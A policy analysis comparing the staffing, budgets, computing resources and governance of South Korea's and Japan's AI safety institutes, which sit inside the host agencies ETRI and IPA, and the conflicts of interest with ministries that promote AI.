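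The Korea AI Safety Institute's careers page directs outside applicants to ETRI. It lists skills in evaluation, such as measuring the performance of language models and getting past their safeguards, and in policy work, such as AI ethics and drafting guidelines. The institute is also interested in people who have worked on the safety of nuclear systems, health care or critical software. This is a sensible way to recruit in a field with few specialists, because engineers from these industries know how to look for failures even if they have never tested a language model, though new staff will need time to learn.

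On 26 June 2024, before the AI safety institute had a director, the government announced that research institutes like ETRI could spend the royalties from their technology on staff. Asia Economy reported that in practice this removed the cap on researchers' salaries, and called ETRI the biggest beneficiary. On 27 June, Bang Seung-chan named Ha Jung-woo of Naver as a candidate for director. Bang argued that the new rules made it possible to recruit the best scholars, and that even top people would want to run the country's only AI safety institute.

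Naver's chief executive earned 600 million won in 2023 before bonuses. The head of the Institute for Basic Science, one of the best-paid leaders of a Korean public research institute, earned 300 million. Ha would have earned less than Naver's chief executive, but ETRI would still have had to pay well above its usual salaries to match a private company, and might have had to pay the new director more than it paid Bang.

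The job went to Kim Myuhng-joo. Ha may have found the pay too low, had other reasons for not taking the job, or never received an offer. But the episode shows one way ETRI was a better host than most, since it could use royalties to pay for expensive staff. Few public bodies earn enough in royalties to do this, and a new AI safety agency would have earned none.

It is less clear that this helped K-AISI hire evaluators. ETRI's president has to divide the royalties among many laboratories, and a team of highly paid engineers costs much more than one highly paid director. The arrangement is also awkward, because the more technology ETRI licenses, the more it can pay the people who may one day have to test that technology.

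### Japan's targets of 60, 100 and 200

Japan's staffing plans for J-AISI grew quickly in December 2025. A draft of the AI Basic Plan called for the institute to expand "immediately" to about twice its staff of roughly 30, according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025). On 19 December the subcommittee proposed a staff of 60, with the British institute as the standard to aim for. The same day, Prime Minister Takaichi told ministers to work towards 200, bringing in people from industry, the universities and every ministry.

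The Cabinet adopted the plan on 23 December, and J-AISI's annual report confirms that the final version kept the doubling of staff. Adnkronos' *Japan Govt Adopts 1st Basic Plan on AI* (2025) presents the extra staff as a response to public concern about AI. Japan's Cabinet Office (2026), in the official English text, links identifying risks quickly to making Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world". The government therefore saw a larger institute partly as a way to get people to use AI.

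The increase that was to happen "immediately" is now planned to take up to about a year. J-AISI still had around 30 people at the end of March 2026, and the Cabinet Office gave the figure as 31 a week later. Under the Cabinet Office's roadmap, J-AISI would reach 60 in the financial year 2026, which ends in March 2027, and 100 by the financial year 2028. The roadmap has no date for reaching 200, which is the prime minister's ambition.

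No public source confirms whether J-AISI has reached 60 staff. Its July 2026 presentation describes its new structure but gives no headcount. In September, Korean figures still put J-AISI at 31, but they match the Cabinet Office's April numbers and probably come from the same source. They are therefore not evidence that J-AISI failed to grow over the summer, when most of the secondees were due.

Even a confirmed total of 60 would need a breakdown of full-time and shared posts. If all 13 secondees came and nobody left, J-AISI would have 44 people and would need 16 more. Hiring 16 full-time engineers would change the institute much more than adding 16 researchers who kept their jobs at RIKEN or NICT and took a second title at J-AISI. A total of 200 would need the same breakdown, since the prime minister's instruction to gather people from everywhere would allow for many shared posts.

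### Comparing six evaluators with an institute of 200

In September 2026, Lee Jeong-heon's figure of six technical evaluators became a headline in the Korean technology press. In the article, 김 compared the six with 34 people in the United States, 31 in Japan and about 200 in Britain. The figure of six is correct, but it covers only one office, while the other three figures cover whole institutes.

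The six belong to K-AISI's seven-person evaluation office, whose other member deals with law and norms. They run models themselves to test whether the models can help with cyber attacks or give out dangerous biological information, and whether prompts can get around their safeguards. Britain's figure of 200 covers everyone at the institute. 김 says over 100 of them are technical staff, which is a better number to compare with the six.

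Counting only technical staff reduces the ratio from about 33 to one to about 17 to one. That comparison is still slightly unfair to Korea, because the British technical staff include people who develop safeguards as well as those who test models, while Korea's six include no researchers from the technology division in K-AISI's founding plan. If K-AISI has reached its planned size of about 30, the British institute as a whole is about seven times as large. The true ratio of technical staff is probably between seven and 17 to one, which is still large enough to support Lee Jeong-heon's point.

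The table puts the available numbers side by side.

| Institute | Everyone | Technical staff | Difficulty in comparing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | About 200, with a target of 300 | 90 experts in September 2025; over 100 in 김's report a year later | Technical staff do more than test models |
| United States | Between 30 and 60; target of 80 | No separate figure | Sources disagree, and some figures are old |
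| Japan | 31 in April 2026; target of 60 by March 2027 | No separate figure | Includes part-time and shared posts |
| Korea | About 30 planned in 2024 | 6 in the evaluation office | Current total unknown; other technical staff left out |

These comparisons are loose, because sources disagree even on the size of the American institute. The Cabinet Office's paper gives it about 30 staff, using information from 2024, and Lee's office gives 34. J-AISI's annual report, published a week before the Cabinet Office's paper, gives about 60. The higher figure may include people on loan, or it may be more recent. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) still described the institute as tiny in November 2026, when it had no permanent leader.

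Korea's six evaluators may have been more than Japan had in April 2026, even though Korea looked small in the Korean headline next to Japan's 31. J-AISI had technical staff at the time, but it could not yet carry out its own evaluations and apparently had no equivalent of the Korean office whose members test models as their main job.

Britain's institute has far more staff by any count. It grew from about 130 people in November 2024 to over 200 by September 2025, adding around 70 people, more than twice J-AISI's entire staff.

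### How much the host agencies are to blame

The number of posts seems to have been the first limit on staffing in both countries. K-AISI opened with a small staff because the Korean government had planned it that way. Japan's government was content with an institute of about 30 people until December 2025, when it decided it wanted a larger one. Neither ETRI nor IPA set these numbers, and a new agency with the same funding would have been the same size.

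Low salaries are hard to blame on the host agencies, even though IPA issues J-AISI's contracts and ETRI issues K-AISI's. NICT, like IPA, follows the civil service scale, and ETRI's royalties gave it more room to raise pay than other Korean institutes had. The British case also shows that a government can allow unusual salaries without creating a separate agency.

The hosts have more influence over the terms of a job. IPA decides how long a specialist's contract lasts and who directs the specialist's work. Outsiders must go through ETRI's recruitment process, and ETRI's president decides whether royalties go to a safety evaluator or to someone in another laboratory. These powers could easily put off a good candidate, particularly one who wants to be sure of reporting to the institute's director. Still, IPA's new contract shows that a host can change its rules within weeks.

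Keeping people may prove harder than finding them. Secondees leave after a year or two, and IPA's specialists must leave when their contracts end, after five years at most. People learn to test frontier models largely by doing it, so J-AISI risks losing officials at about the time they become useful. The Cabinet Office wants to organise J-AISI so that a period there helps a researcher's career, which would make it easier to attract people but would not make them stay. K-AISI may have an advantage because a researcher who already has a career at ETRI can work on AI safety for years without changing employer, though ETRI can also call that researcher back to another project.

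Vacancy figures would show how much harm the hosts do. An institute that has money for 60 people and employs 40 has a problem with its pay, its contracts or its reputation. If it has money for only 40, better hiring rules will improve the quality of its staff but not their number. Lee's figures give the number of people in K-AISI's evaluation office but not the number of approved posts, so they don't show whether ETRI failed to fill the office or the government never paid for a larger one.

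## Budgets and computing power: how money reaches an institute inside another agency

K-AISI had a budget of 8.9 billion won for 2026, according to figures Lee Jeong-heon obtained from MSIT and the institute. J-AISI received 8.8 billion yen from a single supplementary budget, which Japan's parliament passes during the financial year to add to the regular budget. At a little over nine won to the yen, this extra money alone was about nine times K-AISI's whole budget. In both countries the money goes first to a ministry and then to the host agency, and the institute spends it through the host's accounts.

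### The route from the Cabinet Office to J-AISI

The extra money for the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) came from the Cabinet Office's budget, even though METI oversees IPA. Under METI's January 2026 plan for strengthening the institute, the Cabinet Office transfers the money to METI, METI pays it to IPA as an operating grant, and IPA hires companies to do much of the work. A second METI plan funds research on robot safety. That money also passes through METI and IPA, but the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) does the research.

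An operating grant pays for running an agency, which normally has some freedom to move the money between purposes. The January plan gives IPA less freedom than usual because it lists what the money must produce. METI expects a guide to AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), a tool for checking their risks, three datasets, a program for evaluating AI and a design for a certification scheme. IPA can choose the contractors, but METI would notice if the money went to another part of the agency.

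Several bodies can change the amount of money or its purpose before it reaches J-AISI. The cabinet decides what to request from parliament, and parliament can refuse. The Cabinet Office divides its larger budget items among projects, METI writes the project plans, and IPA signs the contracts, with J-AISI's own planning team coming last.

J-AISI has no clear budget line of its own either. The government's table of AI spending in the fiscal 2025 supplementary budget lists strengthening J-AISI as a purpose but gives no amount for it. The money is an unspecified part of a 34.1 billion yen Cabinet Office item, which also covers a study for a test site for AI-controlled robots and other machines. The Cabinet Office published the total of 8.8 billion yen in April 2026.

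The previous year's supplementary budget had given J-AISI only 380 million yen. One project in that budget, which METI described in January 2025, paid for surveys and analysis of AI safety and for sharing the results. METI funded a separate project on AI safety technology through another agency, NEDO, which funds industrial research. A year later, it funded related work on robots through IPA. Some of J-AISI's increase may therefore be research money that would once have gone through NEDO, although this could hardly explain most of a 23-fold rise.

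### What the 8.8 billion yen pays for

内閣府 lists four uses for the money:

- methods for checking the safety of what AI systems write in Japanese, which J-AISI will offer to companies
- guidelines and checking tools for AI agents
- research, guidelines and work on international standards for robots that work alongside people, which AIST will carry out
- a study of how to test frontier models, AI agents and robots before release, including steps towards a dedicated test bed

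Most of this continues J-AISI's earlier work for companies, with more money and newer subjects. Only the last item is about testing frontier models before release, and it funds a study and preparations. METI wants the guides and benchmarks to increase private investment in AI, because it expects companies to spend more once they can check whether a system is safe.

The 8.8 billion yen comes to about 280 million yen for each of J-AISI's 31 staff, and would be almost 150 million each even with 60 people. An office that small cannot spend so much on its own wages and equipment within a year or so, which means a large part has to go to contractors and partner laboratories. This gets tools built quickly, but does less for J-AISI's own ability to evaluate models unless its staff learn to run the tools and adapt them when new models come out.

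The funding's other weakness is that it is temporary. METI's schedule for the guides and benchmarks ends in March 2027, while IPA can now hire specialists for up to five years. A manager who hires an engineer for five years has to trust that someone will fund the last four years of wages. The steady grants that the Liberal Democratic Party's subcommittee had requested would solve this problem. The Cabinet Office agreed in April that the government should look into such grants, aiming to finish in the spring. It also noted that it could jointly supervise J-AISI's work only if parliament changed the law.

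### The route from MSIT to K-AISI

In Korea, MSIT draws up its budget, the cabinet approves it as part of the government's proposal, and the National Assembly votes on it in December. MSIT then funds ETRI, and K-AISI works from ETRI's accounts. The assembly can cut items, but under the constitution it needs the government's consent to increase or add them. Lee Jeong-heon can therefore embarrass the government over K-AISI's budget but cannot get the assembly to raise it against the government's wishes.

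MSIT and K-AISI gave Lee a figure for the institute, so they evidently track its money separately from the rest of ETRI's. Separate tracking is weaker than the independent budget Lee wants to write into the AI Basic Act. A legal right to its own budget would stop ETRI from using K-AISI's money elsewhere and let legislators follow the amount each year without asking for it. There is no sign that ETRI has diverted any of the money so far.

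It is also unclear what the 8.9 billion won includes. ETRI may pay the wages of its permanent researchers at K-AISI from another account, or lend the institute equipment for free, in which case K-AISI has more resources than the 8.9 billion won. But if that sum has to cover wages, rent in Pangyo and computing, little is left for large experiments.

### PBS and ETRI's turn to national missions

For decades, ETRI's researchers had to find part of their own funding. Under the project-based system (PBS), they competed for outside projects, mostly from the government, and used the money to pay for research and wages. A team that lost a competition had to look for another project to support its members.

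Contracts would be a poor way to fund safety testing. Evaluators need to be available when an important model comes out, and researchers with several contracts to finish are not. Contract funding also favours work that somebody wants to buy. Companies may pay for advice that helps them sell a product, but few would pay a public laboratory to look for reasons not to release it.

The government is now abolishing PBS. According to 김 (2026), in the Electronic Times article *[ETRI, 출연연 전략연구사업 앞장]전략연구사업 비중 40%...임무형 R&D에 역량 집중*, the state will give the research institutes steadier money for wages and have them plan "strategic research projects" meant to secure key technologies and solve problems in industry and society. Their share at ETRI is 40 percent, according to the article. At a press conference on 30 September 2026, ETRI's president, Park Se-woong, announced a shift from commissioned research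 to national missions, with AI and digital transformation at the centre.

There is no public evidence that any of this has changed K-AISI's funding. The National Assembly passed the regular 2026 budget in late 2025, and Park had been president for only four months when he announced ETRI's new direction, so his plans probably had little influence on the 8.9 billion won. It is not known how much K-AISI depended on PBS projects, since the government set it up for a specific task and might have funded it separately from the start.

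The reform could still help K-AISI from 2027, because steady wages would let ETRI lend it a good engineer without asking which project would pay for the engineer's time. But ETRI has to decide which missions to pursue, and AI safety would compete with robots, chips and telecommunications, all backed by large industries. If the state does not make safety testing one of its missions, the end of PBS will help K-AISI only a little.

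### Korea's AI budget for 2027

According to Lee Ju-hee's figures, MSIT's 2027 proposal allocates 6.149 trillion won to AI performance and infrastructure (including model building, computing and data) and 27.4 billion won to safety and trust. The first amount is about 224 times the second.

박 reports that MSIT spent nothing in the safety category in 2023 and that its ratio of performance to safety spending was 36 to 1 in 2024. The ratio has grown since then because performance spending rose much faster. For 2027, MSIT proposed raising performance spending by 116 percent and safety spending by 36 percent. Working backwards from these rates gives 2026 budgets of about 2.85 trillion won for performance and 20 billion won for safety, a ratio of roughly 141 to 1.

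A single purchase accounts for much of the 2027 ratio. MSIT wants to spend 3.85 trillion won on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models. According to 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*, this would buy 10,000 of Nvidia's next-generation chips. Without this purchase, the ratio would be about 84 to 1. Building frontier models also costs far more than testing them, so a high ratio is normal for any government that tries to do both.

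The categories are also debatable. 서 mentions plans for AI models that specialise in security and for technology to detect attacks by AI. MSIT groups these with its work on top-level models, but they could reasonably count as safety spending. On the other hand, the 27.4 billion won has to pay for more than evaluation and red teaming, including work on deepfakes and ethics.

Japan's supplementary budget for 2025 set aside 360.5 billion yen for developing AI and 24 billion for making it trustworthy, a ratio of 15 to 1. The comparison is loose because these figures cover one year's extra money and the trust category includes work on false information online. Even so, the difference is too large to come only from how the two governments sort their projects.

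Lee Ju-hee raised the 27.4 billion won at the National Assembly's audit of MSIT on 6 October 2026. According to Edaily's *與이주희 "AI 가속페달만 밟나" 질타…과기부, 12월 안전대책 발표(종합)* (2026), MSIT was to announce safety measures in December. That would leave little time to add money for them to the 2027 budget, so MSIT would probably have to pay for them from existing funds or a later supplementary budget.

The assembly passed the 2027 budget on 2 December. 김 (2026), in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*, reports that the total for AI remained at the 9.4 trillion won that MSIT had proposed in September. K-AISI's budget could have changed without affecting this figure, because rounding to the nearest 0.1 trillion won can hide a change several times as large as the institute's total spending in 2026.

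K-AISI's share for 2027 has not been published. If its budget grows at the same rate as the safety category, it will have about 12 billion won. The rough upper limit is the whole category, 27.4 billion won, which also funds MSIT's other safety projects and is less than a quarter of the British institute's current budget.

### Five GPU servers

K-AISI uses five GPU servers, two of which it rents from a commercial cloud company. Lee Jeong-heon's office argues that five servers are too few to test very large models properly, or to test models without the limits their safeguards impose.

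A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) takes up about two terabytes of memory in a common format that uses two bytes per parameter. A server with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs has 640 gigabytes, so running one copy of the model would take four servers. Evaluators would need fewer if they compressed the model to half that size or used newer GPUs with more memory. Lee's office did not specify which GPUs K-AISI has, but its five servers may be enough to run one such model slowly and too few to test it against thousands of different attacks in a short time.

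Testing a model without its safeguards can take even more computing. Evaluators do this to find out what a criminal could achieve after removing the safeguards from a model that anyone can download. One method is to train the model further on examples in which it obeys harmful requests, which takes much more memory than running the model.

K-AISI's own servers matter less for testing models that a company keeps on its own computers, because the evaluator sends questions over the internet and the company's machines run the model. The shortage of computing power is most serious for the largest open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. An institute can test these models without the developer's permission, so computing power can be the main obstacle.

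Japan had the same problem in April 2026. The Cabinet Office noted that J-AISI, unlike other countries' institutes, did not have its own test bed and computing resources. The stated purpose of the 8.8 billion yen includes providing both, but the listed measures go only as far as work towards a test bed. Under the Cabinet Office's timetable, J-AISI is to build its test environment in roughly the first year and carry out evaluations by the financial year 2028, with help from partners such as IPA and NICT.

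According to 김, Britain's institute has priority access to national computing resources worth £1.5 billion. This costs less than buying the institute its own supercomputer, and researchers elsewhere can use the machines when the institute does not need them.

Korea could do something similar with the 10,000 GPUs it is about to buy. At MSIT's planned price of 385 million won per GPU, K-AISI's entire 2026 budget would buy 23. If the ministry reserved one percent of the 10,000 for safety testing, K-AISI would have 100, compared with the 40 it has now, assuming eight in each of its servers. Ko Byoung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, has asked the government to publish its rules for allocating the GPUs and to reserve some for small companies and universities. MSIT could also reserve some for K-AISI without moving the institute out of ETRI.

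### Does a host agency make an institute poor?

K-AISI is far behind its counterparts, according to figures from Lee's office. The table also includes the Japanese amounts in yen and earlier figures for Britain and the United States from Japan's Cabinet Office (内閣府).

| Institute | Where it sits | Money | What to bear in mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Part of a ministry | About 121.6 billion won | Started with £100 million |
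| United States | Inside NIST, a standards agency | About 23.2 billion won | Had $10 million in 2024 |
| Japan, financial year 2024 | Inside IPA | 380 million yen, or about 3.5 billion won | Supplementary budget only |
| Japan, financial year 2025 | Inside IPA | 8.8 billion yen, or over 80 billion won | Supplementary budget only; includes research by AIST |
| Korea, 2026 | Inside ETRI | 8.9 billion won | May leave out some costs that ETRI pays |

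Until late 2025, these numbers, taken alone, seemed to support the critics of host agencies, because they suggested that institutes inside technical agencies end up poorly funded. The British institute, which answers directly to a ministry, had several times as much money as the American one and far more than the Japanese and Korean ones.

That conclusion has two problems. The British institute is part of a ministry, so its example at most supports moving K-AISI into MSIT, which is the opposite of what Lee wants. Britain had also decided that AI safety was a national priority before it opened the institute, so it would probably have funded the work generously wherever it put it.

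The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the closest match to the Asian ones because it is also part of a technical agency. Its budget is about 2.6 times K-AISI's, a small difference given that the United States has a much larger economy and most of the leading AI companies. This weakens the idea that ETRI is an unusually bad host. If anything, it suggests that a government can care a great deal about AI and still spend little on testing it.

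Staff numbers explain part of the American budget lead and most of the British one. Dividing the budgets by the staff numbers Lee's office used gives around 680 million won per person in the United States and 610 million in Britain. K-AISI's figure would be about 300 million if it has reached its planned staff of 30. K-AISI therefore has fewer people and less to spend on each, which fits the complaint about servers.

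Japan is the best test of whether being inside another agency prevents an institute from getting more money, because J-AISI received 23 times as much supplementary funding as the year before while remaining part of IPA. METI's January 2026 plan names IPA as the recipient of the money, and the Cabinet Office still placed J-AISI inside IPA in April. *AI-IRS* (Nimura, 2026), a May presentation by the institute's chief researcher, gives his post as one in IPA's Digital Infrastructure Center.

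J-AISI's funding grew faster than the government's AI spending as a whole. Supplementary budget funding for AI measures rose from 165.3 billion yen to 438 billion, or about 2.6 times, while J-AISI's funding rose from the equivalent of 0.2 percent of that total to the equivalent of 2 percent. The cabinet approved the economic package behind the larger budget in November 2025, a month before Takaichi called for a staff of 200.

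Being inside IPA may even have helped J-AISI get funding, because METI could pay IPA billions of yen without waiting for a new law. The drawback has more to do with the kind of money J-AISI gets. A ministry can easily give an existing agency a large project with a list of products to deliver, but this does not give the institute a permanent budget for work that nobody can specify in advance, such as examining a model that appears without warning.

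J-AISI was also short of money earlier because Japan divided its spending on trustworthy AI among several ministries. In the regular budget for financial year 2025, the education ministry had 820 million yen for a research centre on the transparency and reliability of generative AI, according to the Cabinet Office (内閣府). This was more than twice what J-AISI had received from the previous supplementary budget. A free-standing institute outside IPA would have faced the same competition from other ministries' projects.

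The Japanese case suggests that low political priority explains K-AISI's small budget better than its place in ETRI does. ETRI may still have an effect, since it is much larger than IPA and has many laboratories of its own to support. But doubling K-AISI's 2026 budget would cost only 0.23 percent of what MSIT plans to spend on GPUs in 2027, and the government could do it without moving the institute.

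## Who directs the institutes: ministries, host agencies and proposals for independence

An institute can have plenty of money and still need permission to spend it on the work its evaluators think most urgent. When critics ask for an independent institute, they may have any of four freedoms in mind:

- choosing work: the institute can test a model or study a danger without waiting for a ministry to ask
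- appointing people: the director picks the staff, and a superior cannot easily remove the director over an awkward result
- spending money: the institute sets priorities within its budget and can change them during the year
- publishing unwelcome findings: the institute can release a result that its ministry, its host agency or a domestic company would prefer to keep quiet

A body can be free to publish, to hire or to set its own budget without having all three freedoms. Grant-funded university researchers usually publish what they like but have little say over how much money they get. An office in a rich ministry may hire whomever it wants but never publish anything critical. The freedom to publish is probably the most valuable to the public, because a test protects few people if nobody outside the government sees the result. Control over hiring and money helps protect that freedom, since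 a minister who cannot stop a report can still leave the people who wrote it without a budget the next year.

### J-AISI and its twelve ministries

Two committees sit between the government and the staff of the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI), according to a June 2025 presentation by the institute. The Cabinet Office leads the Council of AISI, which reviews government policy on AI safety and receives the institute's plans and results. J-AISI's director chairs a steering committee, which assesses the institute's projects. The secretariat in IPA then carries out the projects.

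On this chart, Akiko Murakami, the director, has considerable say over individual projects, provided they fit the policy the ministries have agreed on. IPA houses the secretariat but does not decide what J-AISI studies. However, there is a second line of authority through IPA's payroll. METI's minister appoints IPA's president, who answers to METI for the agency's results.

Twelve ministries and offices take part, up from nine when the institute opened. They include the police and the defence ministry, which worry about attacks and misuse, and the ministries responsible for health, agriculture and transport, fields where a faulty AI system could hurt people.

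This breadth gives J-AISI some protection from METI. METI wants Japanese companies to build and sell more AI, while the health ministry is responsible for patients if a diagnostic system fails. The Cabinet Office is in charge of the council, so METI cannot make J-AISI's policy alone. By July 2026 the secretary general was Suguru Nishimura, who had come from the communications ministry rather than METI.

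The ministries closest to the AI industry still shape much of the work. METI and the communications ministry write Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, which J-AISI's presentation puts at the center of its publications, including its guides on evaluation and red teaming. J-AISI and METI also host the study group on the guidelines together. J-AISI brought mainly private companies into its working group for trying out safety evaluations, which has subgroups on subjects such as health care, robotics and start-ups. This is a sensible way to write advice that companies will use, but J-AISI has little to choose beyond the methods if the two ministries set the framework and companies provide the examples.

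Adding ministries would not change this much, because they all belong to the same government, which has promised in its AI Basic Plan to make Japan the most AI-friendly country in the world. J-AISI may have some room to act independently when METI and the health ministry disagree, but not when the whole cabinet wants good news about Japanese AI.

The large membership also slows J-AISI's work, according to its annual report. Each new member is another ministry that might object to a report. A study of failures in medical AI would concern the health ministry, and one on self-driving cars the transport ministry. Japanese ministries normally consult one another before the government publishes anything that touches their fields. J-AISI's presentation does not show who has to clear its reports, but if this custom applies, more officials would have to clear an unwelcome finding than at an institute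 with a single ministry.

Answering to so many ministries probably slows J-AISI down more than it increases the institute's independence from METI. METI keeps the most practical forms of control, which are its authority over IPA and the project plans that release the money. The Cabinet Office's leading role has helped the institute more than the number of ministries has, since the 8.8 billion yen came from the Cabinet Office's budget.

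### K-AISI, ETRI's president and MSIT

K-AISI has fewer superiors than Japan's institute. Its director heads four sections, according to the Korea AI Safety Institute's *Organization*: support, policy and international work, safety frameworks and evaluation, and research. ETRI's president ranks above the director and has authority over recruitment, contracts and accounts. The National Research Council of Science and Technology, which MSIT oversees, appoints ETRI's president.

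MSIT is also responsible for the AI Basic Act. The Stimson Center explains that under Article 12, the science minister establishes, designates or operates the institute. MSIT also drafted the Act's enforcement decree. On 12 November 2025 it opened a six-week public consultation on the decree, which covers how the ministry designates the institute and how the institute operates, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology opened consultation*.

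The Act therefore protects the institute's function better than the institute itself. The government cannot remove Article 12 without a vote in the National Assembly, but a minister who can designate one body as the safety institute can presumably designate another. A director who displeases the minister has no obvious protection. Changing a decree takes only a cabinet decision, so the government could quickly give the director more control over hiring or publications, but a later government could take that control away just as quickly.

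### The National AI Strategy Committee

The president's AI committee could in principle balance MSIT's influence. President Lee Jae-myung strengthened it in September 2025 and renamed it the National AI Strategy Committee. According to the law firm Shin & Kim's *'AI 컨트롤타워' 국가인공지능전략위원회 구성 본격화* (2025), the committee gained the power to coordinate AI policy between ministries and check their results, and grew from 45 members to 50, with the ministers of defence, health, environment and labour among the additions.

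The Korea AI Safety Institute lists work with the committee's safety and trust subcommittee among its policy tasks. K-AISI therefore acts mainly as an adviser to the committee, which does not employ its staff or run its tests. This role gives K-AISI's director a way to reach people outside MSIT if the ministry ignores a warning.

But the committee and MSIT largely want the same things. They jointly issued *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), the national AI plan for 2026 to 2028, which aims to make Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. The plan has twelve strategic areas, including computing infrastructure, Korean models, talent, regulatory reform, culture and defence. None has safety in its title, although some safety work may come under regulation or international cooperation.

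The committee's full-time vice-chair is Ha Jung-woo, who was once a candidate to lead K-AISI and whose former employer, Naver, makes products that K-AISI may have to examine. In November 2026 the committee decided to set up seven task forces (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). One of them has until June 2027 to find ten additions to the national plan that would prepare Korea for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. K-AISI would be an obvious source of advice for this task force, but because it reports directly to Ha, he could have more influence than K-AISI's director over which extreme risks the government takes up.

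### The AI Policy Center at another agency

MSIT took the same approach again in April 2026, when it designated an AI Policy Center under the AI Basic Act and placed it in the National Information Society Agency (NIA), a public agency that supports the government's digital policy. *인공지능정책센터 출범…AI 정책·기술 지원 맡는다* (강, 2026) reports that the center opened on 30 June with a planned staff of 59 in five teams. NIA's existing AI policy office runs the center, so many of the 59 probably worked there already.

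The center helps the government plan AI policy, follows trends and studies the law. It also measures how the spread of AI affects the economy, jobs and safety, and supports the task force that prepares decrees and guidelines under the AI Basic Act. Some of this work overlaps with K-AISI's policy research and its assessments of the effects of AI.

The division of work could make K-AISI more independent, because evaluators have less reason to defend a rule they did not draft when tests show that it fails. It could also weaken K-AISI's influence, since the people drafting the rules now work in a different agency from those who observe model failures. The effect depends largely on whether the center must consult K-AISI on safety, which 강's report does not cover.

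### What each institute can decide

The table applies the four freedoms to both institutes. It describes formal arrangements, and a respected director may have more freedom in practice.

| | J-AISI | K-AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing work | The director chairs the committee that assesses projects, but ministries set the policy and METI's funding plans specify many of the products | The director plans the work inside ETRI, under an Act and a decree that give the science minister the main role |
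| Appointing people | IPA issues contracts, and ministries and companies choose whom to lend | Applicants go through ETRI's recruitment process |
| Spending money | The Cabinet Office, METI and IPA all make decisions before J-AISI's own planners | MSIT and ETRI control the accounts |
| Publishing unwelcome findings | J-AISI publishes guides and reports under its own name, but it is unclear who can stop one | K-AISI gives evidence to companies and the government, and it is unclear who decides what to make public |

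Both directors seem to have the most freedom in choosing what to work on, at least for small projects that need no new money. K-AISI also gets topics from outside the government. On 12 November 2026, K-AISI and MSIT launched a group of 80 volunteers who report AI errors and dangers, according to 김 (2026), *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*. The institute checks the reports and uses them in its research and evaluations, which makes it harder for a ministry to keep a problem off the agenda by not asking about it.

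Publishing is the least certain of the four. An institute can manage with borrowed staff and restricted funds if its reports are published unchanged. So outsiders would learn more about its independence from a public rule on who approves the reports than from another organization chart.

### Ministries that promote the industry

Japan and South Korea have dealt with a similar conflict in nuclear power. The agency that inspected Japan's nuclear plants belonged to METI, which also promoted nuclear energy. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan gave the job to a new authority outside METI, and Korea took nuclear safety away from its science ministry. The comparison is limited because nuclear regulators can shut down a plant. K-AISI's director, Kim Myuhng-joo, said in November that the institute neither approves nor stops the release of a model. It provides evidence, and companies and the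 government decide what to do.

MSIT's two jobs come from the AI Basic Act. Its first article combines the protection of human rights and dignity with stronger national competitiveness (CSET translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, 2025). *통합적 접근의 명암* (김세진 and 오마르, 2025), a paper for the American think tank ITIF, describes the Act as the first in the world to put AI strategy, industrial promotion and regulation into one law, and argues that this magnifies both the law's strengths and its weaknesses. The paper raises the concern that clumsy regulation will undermine the promotion of the industry. Critics of K-AISI's position worry that promotion will compromise the testing. Both could happen, and MSIT would have to decide which complaint to take more seriously.

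The science ministry's recent decisions lean towards promoting AI. In May 2026 it proposed a way to identify AI products that public bodies should consider first when buying, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026). In September the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, rejected calls for Korea to slow down. 박 (2026), in *배경훈 부총리 “AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지”*, quotes Bae as wanting to press the accelerator on research and industrial use while having brakes that work. Bae argued that slowing down means something quite different for a country that is still catching up than for one in the lead. His position is coherent, but he also oversees the institute that checks AI safety.

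K-AISI has already faced this conflict. Kim said that the institute had done the safety evaluation for the government's programme to develop Korean foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that companies can adapt for their own products. K-AISI's own ministry, MSIT, runs the programme, and Bae has described its models as part of the basis for reaching a world-class level in AI. A bad result would have embarrassed the ministry. Kim gave no results in the interview. A full public report on the models, including their weaknesses, would be good evidence that K-AISI can criticise a project its ministry cares about.

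Kim also told 김 that evaluation in Korea must not place another burden on companies. Kim was talking about companies that have to repeat similar tests in several countries, and wants other governments to accept Korean results. That goal gives K-AISI a reason to be strict, because foreign institutes can test the same models and would soon notice if Korean results were too lenient. Kim's remark could still sound like a promise to go easy on companies, and it resembles an assurance Kim gave in 2024 that the institute would not obstruct their expansion abroad, which Asia Business Daily's *AI Safety Research Institute Director* used as its headline. The pressure to be strict is strongest for models that Korean companies sell abroad and weak for products that only Koreans use.

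METI has a similar conflict of interest, but so far it has mattered less. Japan's AI Promotion Act is openly meant to promote AI, and it begins by describing AI as a technology on which the country's economy and society will build. J-AISI has mostly written guides, which rarely identify a particular company's product as dangerous. If J-AISI starts to test models before release, as the government plans, METI will be responsible for both the success of Japanese AI companies and the agency that houses the institute testing their models.

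### A host that develops AI

ETRI poses a different problem, because it licenses the kind of technology that K-AISI may have to test. ETRI lists K-AISI among its departments, alongside laboratories for AI computing and "creative" AI research, and the same president is in charge of the researchers who develop AI and those who evaluate it.

The overlap between ETRI's research and K-AISI's evaluations is probably small for chatbots, since companies such as Naver and Kakao develop their own models. It is likely to grow with robots and other machines, because ETRI's president, Park Se-woong, wants the laboratory to concentrate on their intelligence. The two may also overlap on AI agents. K-AISI and a Singaporean research institute have studied how to evaluate agents, and Kim wants evaluators to watch agents complete whole tasks in simulated environments.

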